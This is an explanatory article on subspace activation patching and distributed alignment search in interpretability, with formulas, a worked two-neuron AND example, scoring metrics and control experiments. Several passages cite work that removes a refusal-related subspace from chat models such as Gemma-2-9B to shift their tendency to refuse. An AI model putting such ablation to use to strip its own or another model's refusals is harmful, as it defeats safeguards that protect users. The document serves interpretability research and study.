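# Subspace Activation Patching and Distributed Interchange Interventions

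## Background: internal states, patching and features spread over many neurons

Subspace activation patching is a technique for finding out how a neural network stores a piece of information internally and whether it uses that information. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of an internal state with the matching part from a run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output. The replaced part is a subspace, meaning one or a few directions in the space of all the values the state could take. In causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system, this operation is called a distributed interchange intervention. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, and researchers mostly apply it to language models.

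### From a prompt to a next word

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes a new list from the one it receives, typically by taking weighted sums and then applying a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights. A *neuron* is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number it holds for a given input. Researchers also use *activation* for the whole list at one place in the network, and that sense matters most here. An activation in this sense, also called a state, is a vector *h*, which in a large language model often has several thousand coordinates.

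Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token gets a vector, which a stack of layers revises. Inside a layer, attention brings information to each position from earlier positions but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network with its own neurons, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the position's existing vector. This running vector is called the *residual stream*, a term that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made standard.

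After the last layer the model has to turn a state into a choice of word. It holds one vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary, and the raw score, or logit, of a token is the dot product of *u* with the final state *h*. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the resulting probabilities as

P(token) ∝ exp(*h* · *u*).

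Dividing the probability of one candidate by that of another and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(Paris) / P(Rome)] = *h* · (*u*_Paris − *u*_Rome).

The left side is the log odds, and the right side is the difference between the two scores, called the *logit difference*. At the end of the network, the choice between "Paris" and "Rome" therefore depends on one direction in the state, and changes to the state at right angles to that direction don't affect the odds. The formula doesn't guarantee that the choice depends on a single direction in earlier layers.

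### Patching a whole state

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know where inside the model the difference lies. Lincroft and colleagues describe the standard experiment, which takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, the *source input*, and the researcher saves the state *h_s* at one layer and token position. In the second, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, the *base input*, and answers "Rome". In the third, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces its state *h_b* at the chosen layer and position with *h_s*, and the remaining layers compute from there.

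If the answer changes to "Paris", the patched state was enough to produce the source answer in the base context. If it stays "Rome", the information that distinguishes the prompts reached the output by another route. One such run gives little evidence about location, so researchers repeat it across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues changed "Rome" to "Paris" by copying only the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into the same layer of a Colosseum prompt.

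This is causal evidence because the base text and the weights stay fixed while one state changes, so any change in the output must come from that change. A *probe* gives weaker evidence. It is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on saved activations to predict some property of the input. Its success shows that the property is recoverable from the state, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also rely on a correlated property. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to rely partly on language. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that the literature often conflates, that a network *forms* a representation (the step from input to state) and that it *uses* one (the step from state to output). Probes provide evidence only for the first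 claim, since they don't test how the state affects the output.

Whole-state patching gives evidence about whether the model uses the information in a state, but it replaces everything in that state at once. The state at the end of "Colosseum" may carry the city, the country, the fact that the text is in English, and whatever else the model has computed by then. Choosing prompts carefully helps somewhat. If one prompt asks for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country, the landmark stays fixed and only the question varies. But no rewording can produce a building that differs from the Colosseum only in its city.

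### Why a neuron may be the wrong unit

Patching can be limited to the neurons that hold the feature of interest if the network gives each concept its own neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and argues for a distributed one, in which many units share in representing each entity and each unit helps to represent many entities. Its example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, changing the weights for chimpanzees also changes what the network infers about gorillas, so it generalises from one to the other without the extra machinery that a network with one unit per animal would need.

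Subspace patching takes its guiding idea from Paul Smolensky's chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", in the second volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) credit Smolensky with proposing that a pattern of activity can become interpretable when described along new axes, which need not line up with individual neurons.

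Evidence from trained networks largely supports the group's view. Many of their neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites evidence from Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and from Geva and colleagues, who in 2020 found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

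One explanation is *superposition*, in which a state stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. It stored more than two when each feature was usually absent.

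This scheme is useful only if the features are rarely present together, because some combinations produce the wrong reading. For example, the five directions could point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with each feature's reading being the dot product of the state with its direction. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far corners read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.19 while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so the same procedure leaves only the absent feature.

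Apart from crowding, individual coordinates can be hard to interpret because the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary. Multiplying all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix *M*, and the weights that act on them by its inverse, leaves the model's computation unchanged but changes what every coordinate of the word vectors represents. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for places where the architecture singles out the coordinates, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. The same argument largely applies to the residual stream. Layers access it mainly through weight matrices, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

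### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

If neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the next simplest candidate. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when each feature *i* has a direction *W_i* and the state is the sum

*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …,

where *x_i* is the strength of the feature. The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the step from features to state has to be linear. Early evidence came from word vectors, where the offset from "king" to "queen" is roughly the offset from "man" to "woman". The claim that networks generally work like this is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

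The linear representation hypothesis is defined differently in different papers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family", and it helps to distinguish three members of that family in experiments.

The *reading* form is the claim that the dot product of the state with some fixed direction gives the feature's value, or its log odds. A linear probe tests this, but the result can depend heavily on how one describes the feature. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues, whereas probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

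According to the *steering* form, moving the state along some direction changes the network's behaviour as if the feature had changed, without affecting anything else. Researchers test this by adding a vector to the state, for example one that switches the output from English to French.

A concept's reading direction and steering direction can differ. Suppose a network's state has two coordinates, and the network reads gender along (1, 0) and language along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises the gender reading by 1 but also raises the language reading by 0.6. Changing gender alone requires a vector at right angles to the language direction, such as (0.8, −0.6). Park and colleagues prove the general version for the final layer: a steering vector for one concept must have a positive dot product with that concept's reading direction and a dot product of zero with the reading direction of every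 concept that can vary independently of it. They make the two directions coincide by redefining what counts as a right angle, using the covariance of the model's output word vectors. Lee and colleagues caution that the proofs do not cover intermediate layers, where experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure.

The *subspace* form is the most demanding because it requires the same low-dimensional subspace to serve for both reading and writing. The feature can be read from the state's position in the subspace, and changing that position changes the behaviour to match. A subspace swap tests this form by giving the base state the source state's position in the subspace. In the example of gender and language, no single direction gives a clean swap. A swap also leaves the experimenter less freedom than adding a vector does, because a real source input determines the size of the change,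 and the experimenter cannot keep increasing it until the behaviour changes.

All three forms concern one feature at a time. To describe how many features they hold for, Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, and a weak one, that some are. Known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, contradict the strong hypothesis. The weak one is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that failed was not one of the linear ones. They propose stating each claim for a named model, a place in it, a feature and a dataset, and saying whether the claim concerns formation or use. Results can differ greatly between datasets. For example, GloVe, an early set of word vectors, got 75% of analogies right on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

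### Changing one feature and leaving the rest

Geiger and colleagues built a very small network that shows what a subspace swap has to achieve. It takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. For the input (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and for every other input it falls short, so the network is always right.

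With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying *x*₁ from source to base should change the answer to "true". Copying the first neuron gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network does keep a separate record of *x*₁, but it lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. Copying the component along that direction raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". Patching the whole state also works with this source, but only because the two inputs share the same *x*₂. With (1, 0) as the source, patching the whole state copies the wrong *x*₂ as well and gives "false", while copying only the component along (0.94, 0.34) still gives "true".

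*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that interventions that overwrite whole variables cannot isolate a quantity distributed over overlapping sets of neurons. The toy network's designers chose the rotation, so the right direction is known in advance, but nobody knows it for a trained model, where there may be no direction that changes one feature without affecting others at all. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest obstacle, which is that three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space cannot all lie at right angles, so changing one is bound to disturb another. The practical problem is therefore to find the directions that carry one feature in a state with thousands of dimensions, and to replace the state's value along those directions while leaving the rest as the base input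 made it.

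## How a subspace is patched, chosen and scored

### The projector formula

Let *h_b* and *h_s* be the base and source states at one layer and token position, each a list of *d* numbers. To patch a *k*-dimensional subspace, take *k* perpendicular unit vectors that span it and make them the columns of a matrix *V*. Multiplying a state by *V*ᵀ gives its *k* coordinates inside the subspace, and multiplying these by *V* turns them back into a vector of *d* numbers. The matrix *P* = *VV*ᵀ is therefore a *projector*: it keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. Patching subtracts the base state's part in the subspace and adds the source state's part:

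*h* = *h_b* − *Ph_b* + *Ph_s* = *h_b* + *P*(*h_s* − *h_b*).

The number *k* is the *rank* of the patch. At rank one, *V* is a single unit vector *v*, and the formula becomes *h* = *h_b* + [*v* · (*h_s* − *h_b*)]*v*. This moves the base state along *v* until its component along *v* equals the source's.

Geiger and colleagues, who introduced the operation in 2023, describe it as a recipe: rotate both states into new coordinates, copy some coordinates from source to base, and rotate back. To see that the recipe and the formula agree, let *R* be a rotation whose first *k* rows are the columns of *V*, and let *S* be the matrix that keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the others to zero. The recipe gives

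*h* = *R*⁻¹[*Rh_b* + *S*(*Rh_s* − *Rh_b*)] = *h_b* + *R*⁻¹*SR*(*h_s* − *h_b*).

The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so *R*⁻¹*SR* = *R*ᵀ*SR*. *S* keeps only the first *k* rows of *R*, so this product equals *VV*ᵀ, and the other rows have no effect on the patch.

The patch depends on the subspace, not on the vectors used to describe it. If *Q* is a *k*-by-*k* rotation, then the columns of *VQ* differ from those of *V* but span the same subspace, and (*VQ*)(*VQ*)ᵀ = *VQQ*ᵀ*V*ᵀ = *VV*ᵀ. So when a search returns a two-dimensional subspace, the two columns of *V* have no separate meaning.

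Older kinds of patching are special cases. If the columns of *V* are coordinate axes, the formula patches individual neurons. If *k* = *d*, *P* is the identity matrix and the formula patches the whole state. Replacing *P* with *I* − *P* patches everything except the subspace, which gives the same state as patching the subspace from base into source.

### The AND network worked through

The two-neuron AND network described earlier illustrates the formula. Its score is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8, and a positive score means "true". The base input (0, 1) gives the state (−0.34, 0.94) and a score of −1.20, while the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28) and a score of 0.08.

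Patching the first neuron raises the base score only to −0.26, so the answer wrongly stays "false". Patching along *v* = (0.94, 0.34) adds the whole difference between the two states and raises the score to 0.08.

The source (1, 0) is more informative because it differs from the base in both inputs. Its state is (0.94, 0.34), which differs from the base state by (1.28, −0.60). The component of that difference along *v* is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00. The patch therefore adds 1.00 × *v* and again produces (0.60, 1.28), the state the network computes for the input (1, 1).

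That last coincidence occurs because this network's four possible states are the corners of a square, so a swap along one side always ends at another corner. In general, a patched state need not match any state that a real input produces. The step from *h_b* to the patched state is *P*(*h_s* − *h_b*), and the remaining step to *h_s* is (*I* − *P*)(*h_s* − *h_b*). These steps are perpendicular, so by Thales' theorem the patched state lies on the sphere whose diameter joins *h_b* and *h_s*, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If the subspace accounts for half of the squared distance between the two states, the patched state is 71% of the full distance from each, so it may resemble neither. Researchers call a state unlike any that natural inputs produce *off-distribution*, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

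### Several sources, and separate directions for reading and writing

One patch can take different variables from different inputs. If the subspaces with projectors *P*₁, *P*₂, … are perpendicular to one another, and *h*₁, *h*₂, … are the states for the different sources, the patched state is

*h* = *h_b* + *P*₁(*h*₁ − *h_b*) + *P*₂(*h*₂ − *h_b*) + ….

In the AND network, we can start from the input (0, 0) and patch in *x*₁ from the source (1, 0) and *x*₂ from the source (0, 1). The result is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is "true", although the network outputs "false" for each of the three inputs. This kind of test is harder to pass by accident, because the network must combine two separately patched variables to produce the right answer.

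The *alignment map* is the function applied to a state before the swap. It is a rotation in the recipe above, but some researchers allow any invertible matrix *A*. The patch is then *h_b* + *A*⁻¹*SA*(*h_s* − *h_b*). Applying *A*⁻¹*SA* twice still has the same effect as applying it once, but it is usually an *oblique* projector, which reads and writes along different directions. When the patch swaps a single coordinate, *A*⁻¹*SA* = *uw*ᵀ, where *w* is the first row of *A*, *u* is the first column of *A*⁻¹, and *w* · *u* = 1. The patch adds *u* scaled by the difference between source and base along *w*.

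This extra freedom solves the earlier problem of gender and language, where a network reads gender along (1, 0) and language along (0.6, 0.8) and no single direction gives a clean swap. Reading along *w* = (1, 0) and writing along *u* = (1, −0.75) changes the gender reading by exactly the right amount and leaves the language reading unchanged, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

This freedom has two drawbacks. First, oblique patches can leave the sphere. If the two states differ by (1, 0), this patch moves the base state by 1.25, which is more than its distance of 1 from the source state. Second, oblique patches make it easier to connect two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such connections with linear alignment maps, and they argue that rotations can produce them too.

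### Removing a direction or adding a vector

Two related operations use no source input. *Removal* sets the state's part in the subspace to zero, giving (*I* − *P*)*h*. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with adjustable strength, *h* − *αPh*, to study how chat models refuse requests. Removal can show that the network depends on something in the subspace, but not what the different values there represent. Zero may also be an unnatural value. If every real input gives a reading between 5 and 7, setting the reading to 0 can disrupt later layers simply because they weren't trained on such states.

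*Steering* adds a chosen vector, giving *h* + *αv*, where the experimenter picks the size *α*. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues note that a successful interchange implies some ability to control the network, but the ability to control it doesn't imply that an interchange will succeed. For example, a direction that has the same reading for every input carries no information about the input. Steering along it may change the output a great deal, but swapping it changes nothing because the source and base have the same reading.

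### What the patch should do: high-level models

Researchers judge a swap by whether it has the effect their hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is a *high-level model*, a simple algorithm with named variables that the network may be carrying out. For the landmark prompts, the algorithm might look up the landmark's city, store it in a variable *city*, and then print it. To predict the effect of a patch, the researcher runs this algorithm on the base input, sets *city* to the value it has for the source input, and lets the algorithm finish.

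An *alignment* pairs each variable of the high-level model with a part of the network, here a subspace at some layer and position. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if patching a subspace always makes the network give the same answer as the high-level model gives when the matching variable is set.

Interventions are needed to distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary input. For example, one algorithm for AND stores *x*₁ and *x*₂ separately and combines them at the end, while another computes the answer at once and stores only that. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying *x*₁ from the source into the base should give "true" in the first algorithm, while copying the stored answer should give "false" in the second.

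Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of patches after which the network's answer equals the high-level model's. If base and source are always the same input, Geiger and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction*, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The AND network is small enough to score every combination of base and source for the variable *x*₁:

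| What the patch copies | Score with base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Score with base (0, 1), source (1, 0) | Correct, all 16 pairs | Correct, 4 pairs where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 | −1.20 | 12 | 0 |
| First neuron | −0.26 | 0.08 | 15 | 3 |
| Whole state | 0.08 | −0.52 | 12 | 3 |
| Direction (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 16 | 4 |

Without a patch, the IIA is already 75%, because for most pairs the correct answer after the swap is the one the network was already giving. Patching the first neuron gives 94%, even though the network does not store *x*₁ there. An IIA figure therefore means little without the no-patch score and a description of the pairs. Pairs where the answer should change test whether the patch moves the variable, while those where it should stay the same test whether the patch disturbs anything else.

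### Choosing the subspace without running the patch

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an approximation that helps in comparing the methods for choosing *V*. Write *Δ* for *h_s* − *h_b*, and *g* for the gradient of the logit difference, the direction in which a small change of the state raises it fastest. To first order, patching one direction *v* changes the logit difference by

(*v* · *Δ*)(*v* · *g*).

The factor *v* · *Δ* measures how much the two inputs differ along *v*, and *v* · *g* measures how strongly the output responds to movement along *v*. A patch has an effect only if both are non-zero, but most methods use just one of them.

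The simplest way to choose a subspace is to use the *difference of class means*. The researcher averages the states for each class, say singular and plural subjects, and takes the direction from one average to the other. The weight vector of a *linear probe* gives another direction, and a probe with several outputs gives the subspace that its weight vectors span. Neither method tests whether the network's later layers respond to the direction or subspace it finds.

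Sometimes a probe finds a subspace that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on nested brackets and used a probe to find a subspace of the state from which a distance could be read. Removing 2, 4 or 8 dimensions of this subspace left the behaviour unchanged, while removing the same number of random dimensions substantially reduced accuracy.

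*Principal components* are the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. Sharma and colleagues run each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, subtract the matched states, and use the principal components of the differences to span the subspace. Subtracting cancels much of what the two prompts share, but the direction with the most variation may still reflect wording or topic and have little influence on the answer.

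The *gradient* has the opposite weakness. It finds directions that affect the output, but the inputs may hardly differ along them. At the end of the network, the gradient for "Paris" against "Rome" is nearly the direction *u*_Paris − *u*_Rome, regardless of the prompts.

All of these methods start from a concept or an output that somebody has named. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead divide the whole state into perpendicular subspaces without labels. They start from the fact that the values of one variable exclude each other: if the previous word is "the", it cannot also be "a". Seen within a subspace that holds a single such variable, the states cluster along a few lines, and each has a close neighbour. A subspace that mixes halves of two variables contains many combinations of their values, which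 spreads the states out. The method therefore rotates the states, cuts the new coordinates into groups, and trains the rotation to minimise

the sum over groups of the average distance from each state to its nearest neighbour, measured within that group.

During training, the method merges groups that share a lot of information. These merges determine the number and size of the subspaces. In a toy model that compressed two sets of 20 mutually exclusive features into 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly.

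Huang and Hahn then tested the method on GPT-2 Small. Researchers had already traced how this early language model handles a few tasks. For each of five pieces of information, such as the previous word or the position of a name, Huang and Hahn patched each subspace separately to see whether one accounted for most of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces contribute equally and approaches 1 if one contributes everything. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation, 0.38 for the better of two arrangements of principal components, and 0.56 for groups of features from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite a state as a short list of active features). The autoencoder groups did better on some of the five, including the subject's name in layer 8. The method had the highest average even though its training did not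 use the model's outputs.

### Learning the subspace from the patch itself

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, optimises the patch directly. It adjusts *V* until patching the subspace makes the network answer as the high-level model predicts, so both factors in the formula above count. In outline:

```
freeze the network's weights
V ← random matrix with k perpendicular unit columns

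repeat for many (base, source) pairs:
    target ← high-level model's answer to base,
             with its variable set to the source's value
    h_b, h_s ← network's states at the chosen layer and position
    h ← h_b + V Vᵀ (h_s − h_b)
    answer ← network run on base, continuing from h
    loss ← −log(probability of target in answer)
    V ← V adjusted by gradient descent to lower the loss,
        keeping its columns perpendicular and of length 1

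measure accuracy on new pairs
```

The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's patched output and the target. The gradient passes back through the network's later layers, but the update changes only *V*, leaving the network and the high-level model fixed. DAS can therefore only look for a part of the state that already has the required effect, and cannot teach the network a new skill by altering its weights.

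The columns of *V* must stay perpendicular and of unit length for *VV*ᵀ to be a projector. If one column grew to length 1.1, the patch would add 1.21 times the true difference along that column, and training could improve the score by exaggerating the source. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by computing the matrix from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, which is available in standard software such as PyTorch.

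Researchers have to choose the layer, position and rank themselves, because gradient descent does not set them. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), a study of how language models tell metaphorical from literal sentences, followed a common procedure. It first patched whole states to find the most influential position, which was the full stop after the sentence in question. It then trained the subspace at that position for 1,000 steps and kept the layer with the highest IIA. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead trained a separate direction at every layer and every position of its sentence templates. This takes more compute but maps where a direction can be found.

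*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS also needs a manual search over the rank. A later variant learns the rank instead. If the rank is too low, the patch may miss part of the variable. If it is too high, the patch also transfers other variables. At rank *d*, every *V* patches the whole state, so there is nothing to learn.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed subspaces. For each of five categories of request that Gemma-2-9B tends to refuse, they found a subspace, removed it, and measured the change in the model's log odds of refusing. Removing one dimension produced a change of 2.1 for the targeted category and 1.2 for the other categories. With two dimensions, the changes were 4.3 and 3.8. With three, they were 4.2 and 5.1, so the third dimension increased the side effects without adding to the intended effect.

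### When two scores disagree

IIA counts right and wrong answers. The main alternative measures how far the patch moves the logit difference between the source answer and the base answer, as a share of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (*z*_patched − *z*_base) / (*z*_source − *z*_base),

where *z* is the logit difference. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it moved the logit difference all the way to its value in the source run. This formula assumes that the patch should produce the source's own answer, which is true in most experiments with two contrasting prompts.

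The AND network's score can serve as *z*. Patching the first neuron moved the score from −1.20 to −0.26, and the source score was 0.08. This is a recovery of 73%, but it counts as a failure under IIA because the answer didn't change. Unlike IIA, the logit difference measures partial recovery, which is useful if several positions or layers each contribute a little.

Two patches can also have the same IIA but different recoveries. Suppose the unpatched logit difference is −4 for the base and 4 for the source. One patch brings the base to 4 and another brings it to 16. Both produce the source answer, so both have an IIA of 100%, but their recoveries are 100% and 250%. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that IIA doesn't measure this excess whenever copying the whole state would already have produced the right answer. Patches with a larger effect than copying the whole source state are common with DAS,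 so a patch with a high IIA may not reproduce normal behaviour.

Mean recovery can be 100% when half the pairs are at 200% and half at 0%, in which case IIA would be near 50%. Studies also differ in what they count as correct for IIA. Some require the target to be the most likely word in the whole vocabulary, while others only require it to be more likely than the base answer, which a patch can achieve even when a third word is more likely than both.

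### Basic controls

Because DAS searches a large space, a good score on its training pairs proves little. The first precaution is to score the subspace on inputs not used in the search, preferably with new names or sentence templates. These inputs should not be used to choose the layer and rank either, because the best score from several hundred combinations is an optimistic estimate.

Testing on new inputs reveals directions that fit only particular examples, but some artefacts remain because a shift shared by all examples carries over to new ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions with the usual cross-entropy loss on RAVEL, a benchmark of factual attributes such as the language spoken in a city. On the test prompts, a single direction could move the output further than the source input did in 224 cases, and the learned direction did so in 223 of them.

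Another check replaces the subspace with a random one of the same rank. To make one, researchers fill a *d*-by-*k* matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and make its columns perpendicular. Sharma and colleagues did this at rank two in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 15 random subspaces per layer. Removing the learned subspaces had 147 to 319 times the effect of removing the random ones.

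Ratios like these are less impressive than they look. A random subspace contains, on average, only *k*/*d* of a state's squared length, about 0.05% for two dimensions out of 4,096, so almost any subspace the model uses will beat it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) raises this objection to its own control, which matched the rank and the layers but not the share of the state that the subspace contained. The control also used only one random subspace.

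A stricter control uses a subspace with plenty of variation but no known link to the concept. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compared a language model with a version further trained by reinforcement learning, and copied parts of the second model's states into the first. Patching random eight-dimensional subspaces closed 10% of the accuracy gap between the two models. Patching the eight leading principal components closed 25%, and patching the paper's estimated 16-dimensional "thinking" subspace closed 60%. The principal components are the better comparison, though not quite a fair one, because they span half as many dimensions as the "thinking" subspace.

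Researchers can also check the search by running it on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed a comparison task at chance. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, IIA rose, because so many random directions were available that some combination had the desired effect. This check is particularly relevant to language models because their states are very wide.

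Finally, one can patch the whole state at the same layer and position, which requires no learning. If the patch covers every position in a layer and the prompts have equal length, the output must equal the source's, because nothing computed after that layer depends on the base text. If it covers a single position, its effect has to be measured, because other positions still carry information from the base. Either way, the patch shows how much the difference between the two inputs matters at that place.

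### What success and failure imply

A successful swap on new inputs shows that the source and base states differ along the subspace in a way that tracks the variable, and that moving the state along the subspace changes the output accordingly. This is more than a probe can show, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses this difference to produce its output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this gap with a two-dimensional example. Suppose the inputs differ only in the first coordinate, with *Δ* = (1, 0), and the later layers respond only to the second, with *g* = (0, 1). Copying the whole state then leaves the output unchanged. But patching along the diagonal *v* = (0.71, 0.71) moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and raises the logit difference by 0.5. The first coordinate of *v* detects the feature and the second controls the output, but only the patch links them. Sutter and colleagues conclude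 that matching the high-level model under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Successful patching doesn't show that the subspace is unique or that it holds only the named variable. If city and country always change together in the test pairs, a subspace for one will pass as a subspace for the other. Distinguishing them requires a high-level model that makes different predictions for the two variables, and test pairs that include cases where those predictions differ.

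If patching a particular subspace fails, this shows only that swapping it at that place is not enough to change the variable. It rules out the proposed direction, but a better one may exist. If DAS fails, the rank may be too low, training may have stopped at a poor solution, or the high-level model may be wrong. The network may also hold copies of the variable at several positions, so that changing one has no effect, or encode the variable along a curve that no small linear subspace captures.

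Whole-state patching narrows these possibilities. If it also fails, the information that decides the answer probably doesn't pass through that place alone, and a subspace search there was unlikely to find the network's own mechanism. If it succeeds but repeated low-rank searches fail, the information is present and the network uses it, so the case against a low-dimensional linear code there is much stronger.

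## Equality, entailment and price comparison: the first variables found in learned subspaces

The AND network represents its inputs separately because its designers chose the weights by hand. Geiger and colleagues first used DAS to test whether networks that learn a task from examples also have separate representations of the steps a person might take to solve it.

### Do two pairs of objects match in the same way?

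The main task comes from psychology, where researchers use it to test relational reasoning. A network receives four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and must decide whether (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a random vector, and the network is a three-layer feedforward network with ReLU activations. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered every test question correctly on new vectors.

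The natural algorithm computes whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, then compares the two results. Other algorithms give the same answers, including one that stores only whether *w* = *x* and leaves everything else to the final step, and one that stores only the identity of *w*. Patching can distinguish between these algorithms. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, C, D, E), the first pair matches in both inputs, so copying the value of *w* = *x* should leave the answer "true". Copying the identity of *w* would turn the base into (C, A, B, B), and the answer should become "false".

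Geiger and colleagues searched for each algorithm's variables at every layer. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the first layer, across networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer and subspaces of various sizes. Random guessing gives an IIA of about 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | Learned subspaces | Search over groups of neurons | Nearest neuron-aligned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
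| *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| *w* = *x* only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of *w* | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The natural algorithm reached an accuracy of 0.97 with 16 neurons and two dimensions per relation, but needed eight dimensions per relation for a perfect score. Two eight-dimensional subspaces fill the whole layer, so the perfect score shows how to divide the state between the two relations but not how few dimensions each one needs. Accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.67 in the second layer and to about 0.50 in the third, as expected if the network had by then merged the two relations into a single answer.

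These accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the subspaces. That matters little for this network, because the search could hardly have memorised its 640,000 training pairs. Choosing a *k*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space means setting *k*(*d* − *k*) free numbers, which is 64 for eight dimensions out of 16.

The comparison with neurons is less secure because the "brute-force" search tried only runs of adjacent neurons. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest one that only reorders neurons and flips signs beat that method by 0.13 without any search. The best choice of neurons may do better still. An exhaustive search would have been feasible for the smaller network, since there are only 12,870 ways to split its 16 neurons into two groups of eight.

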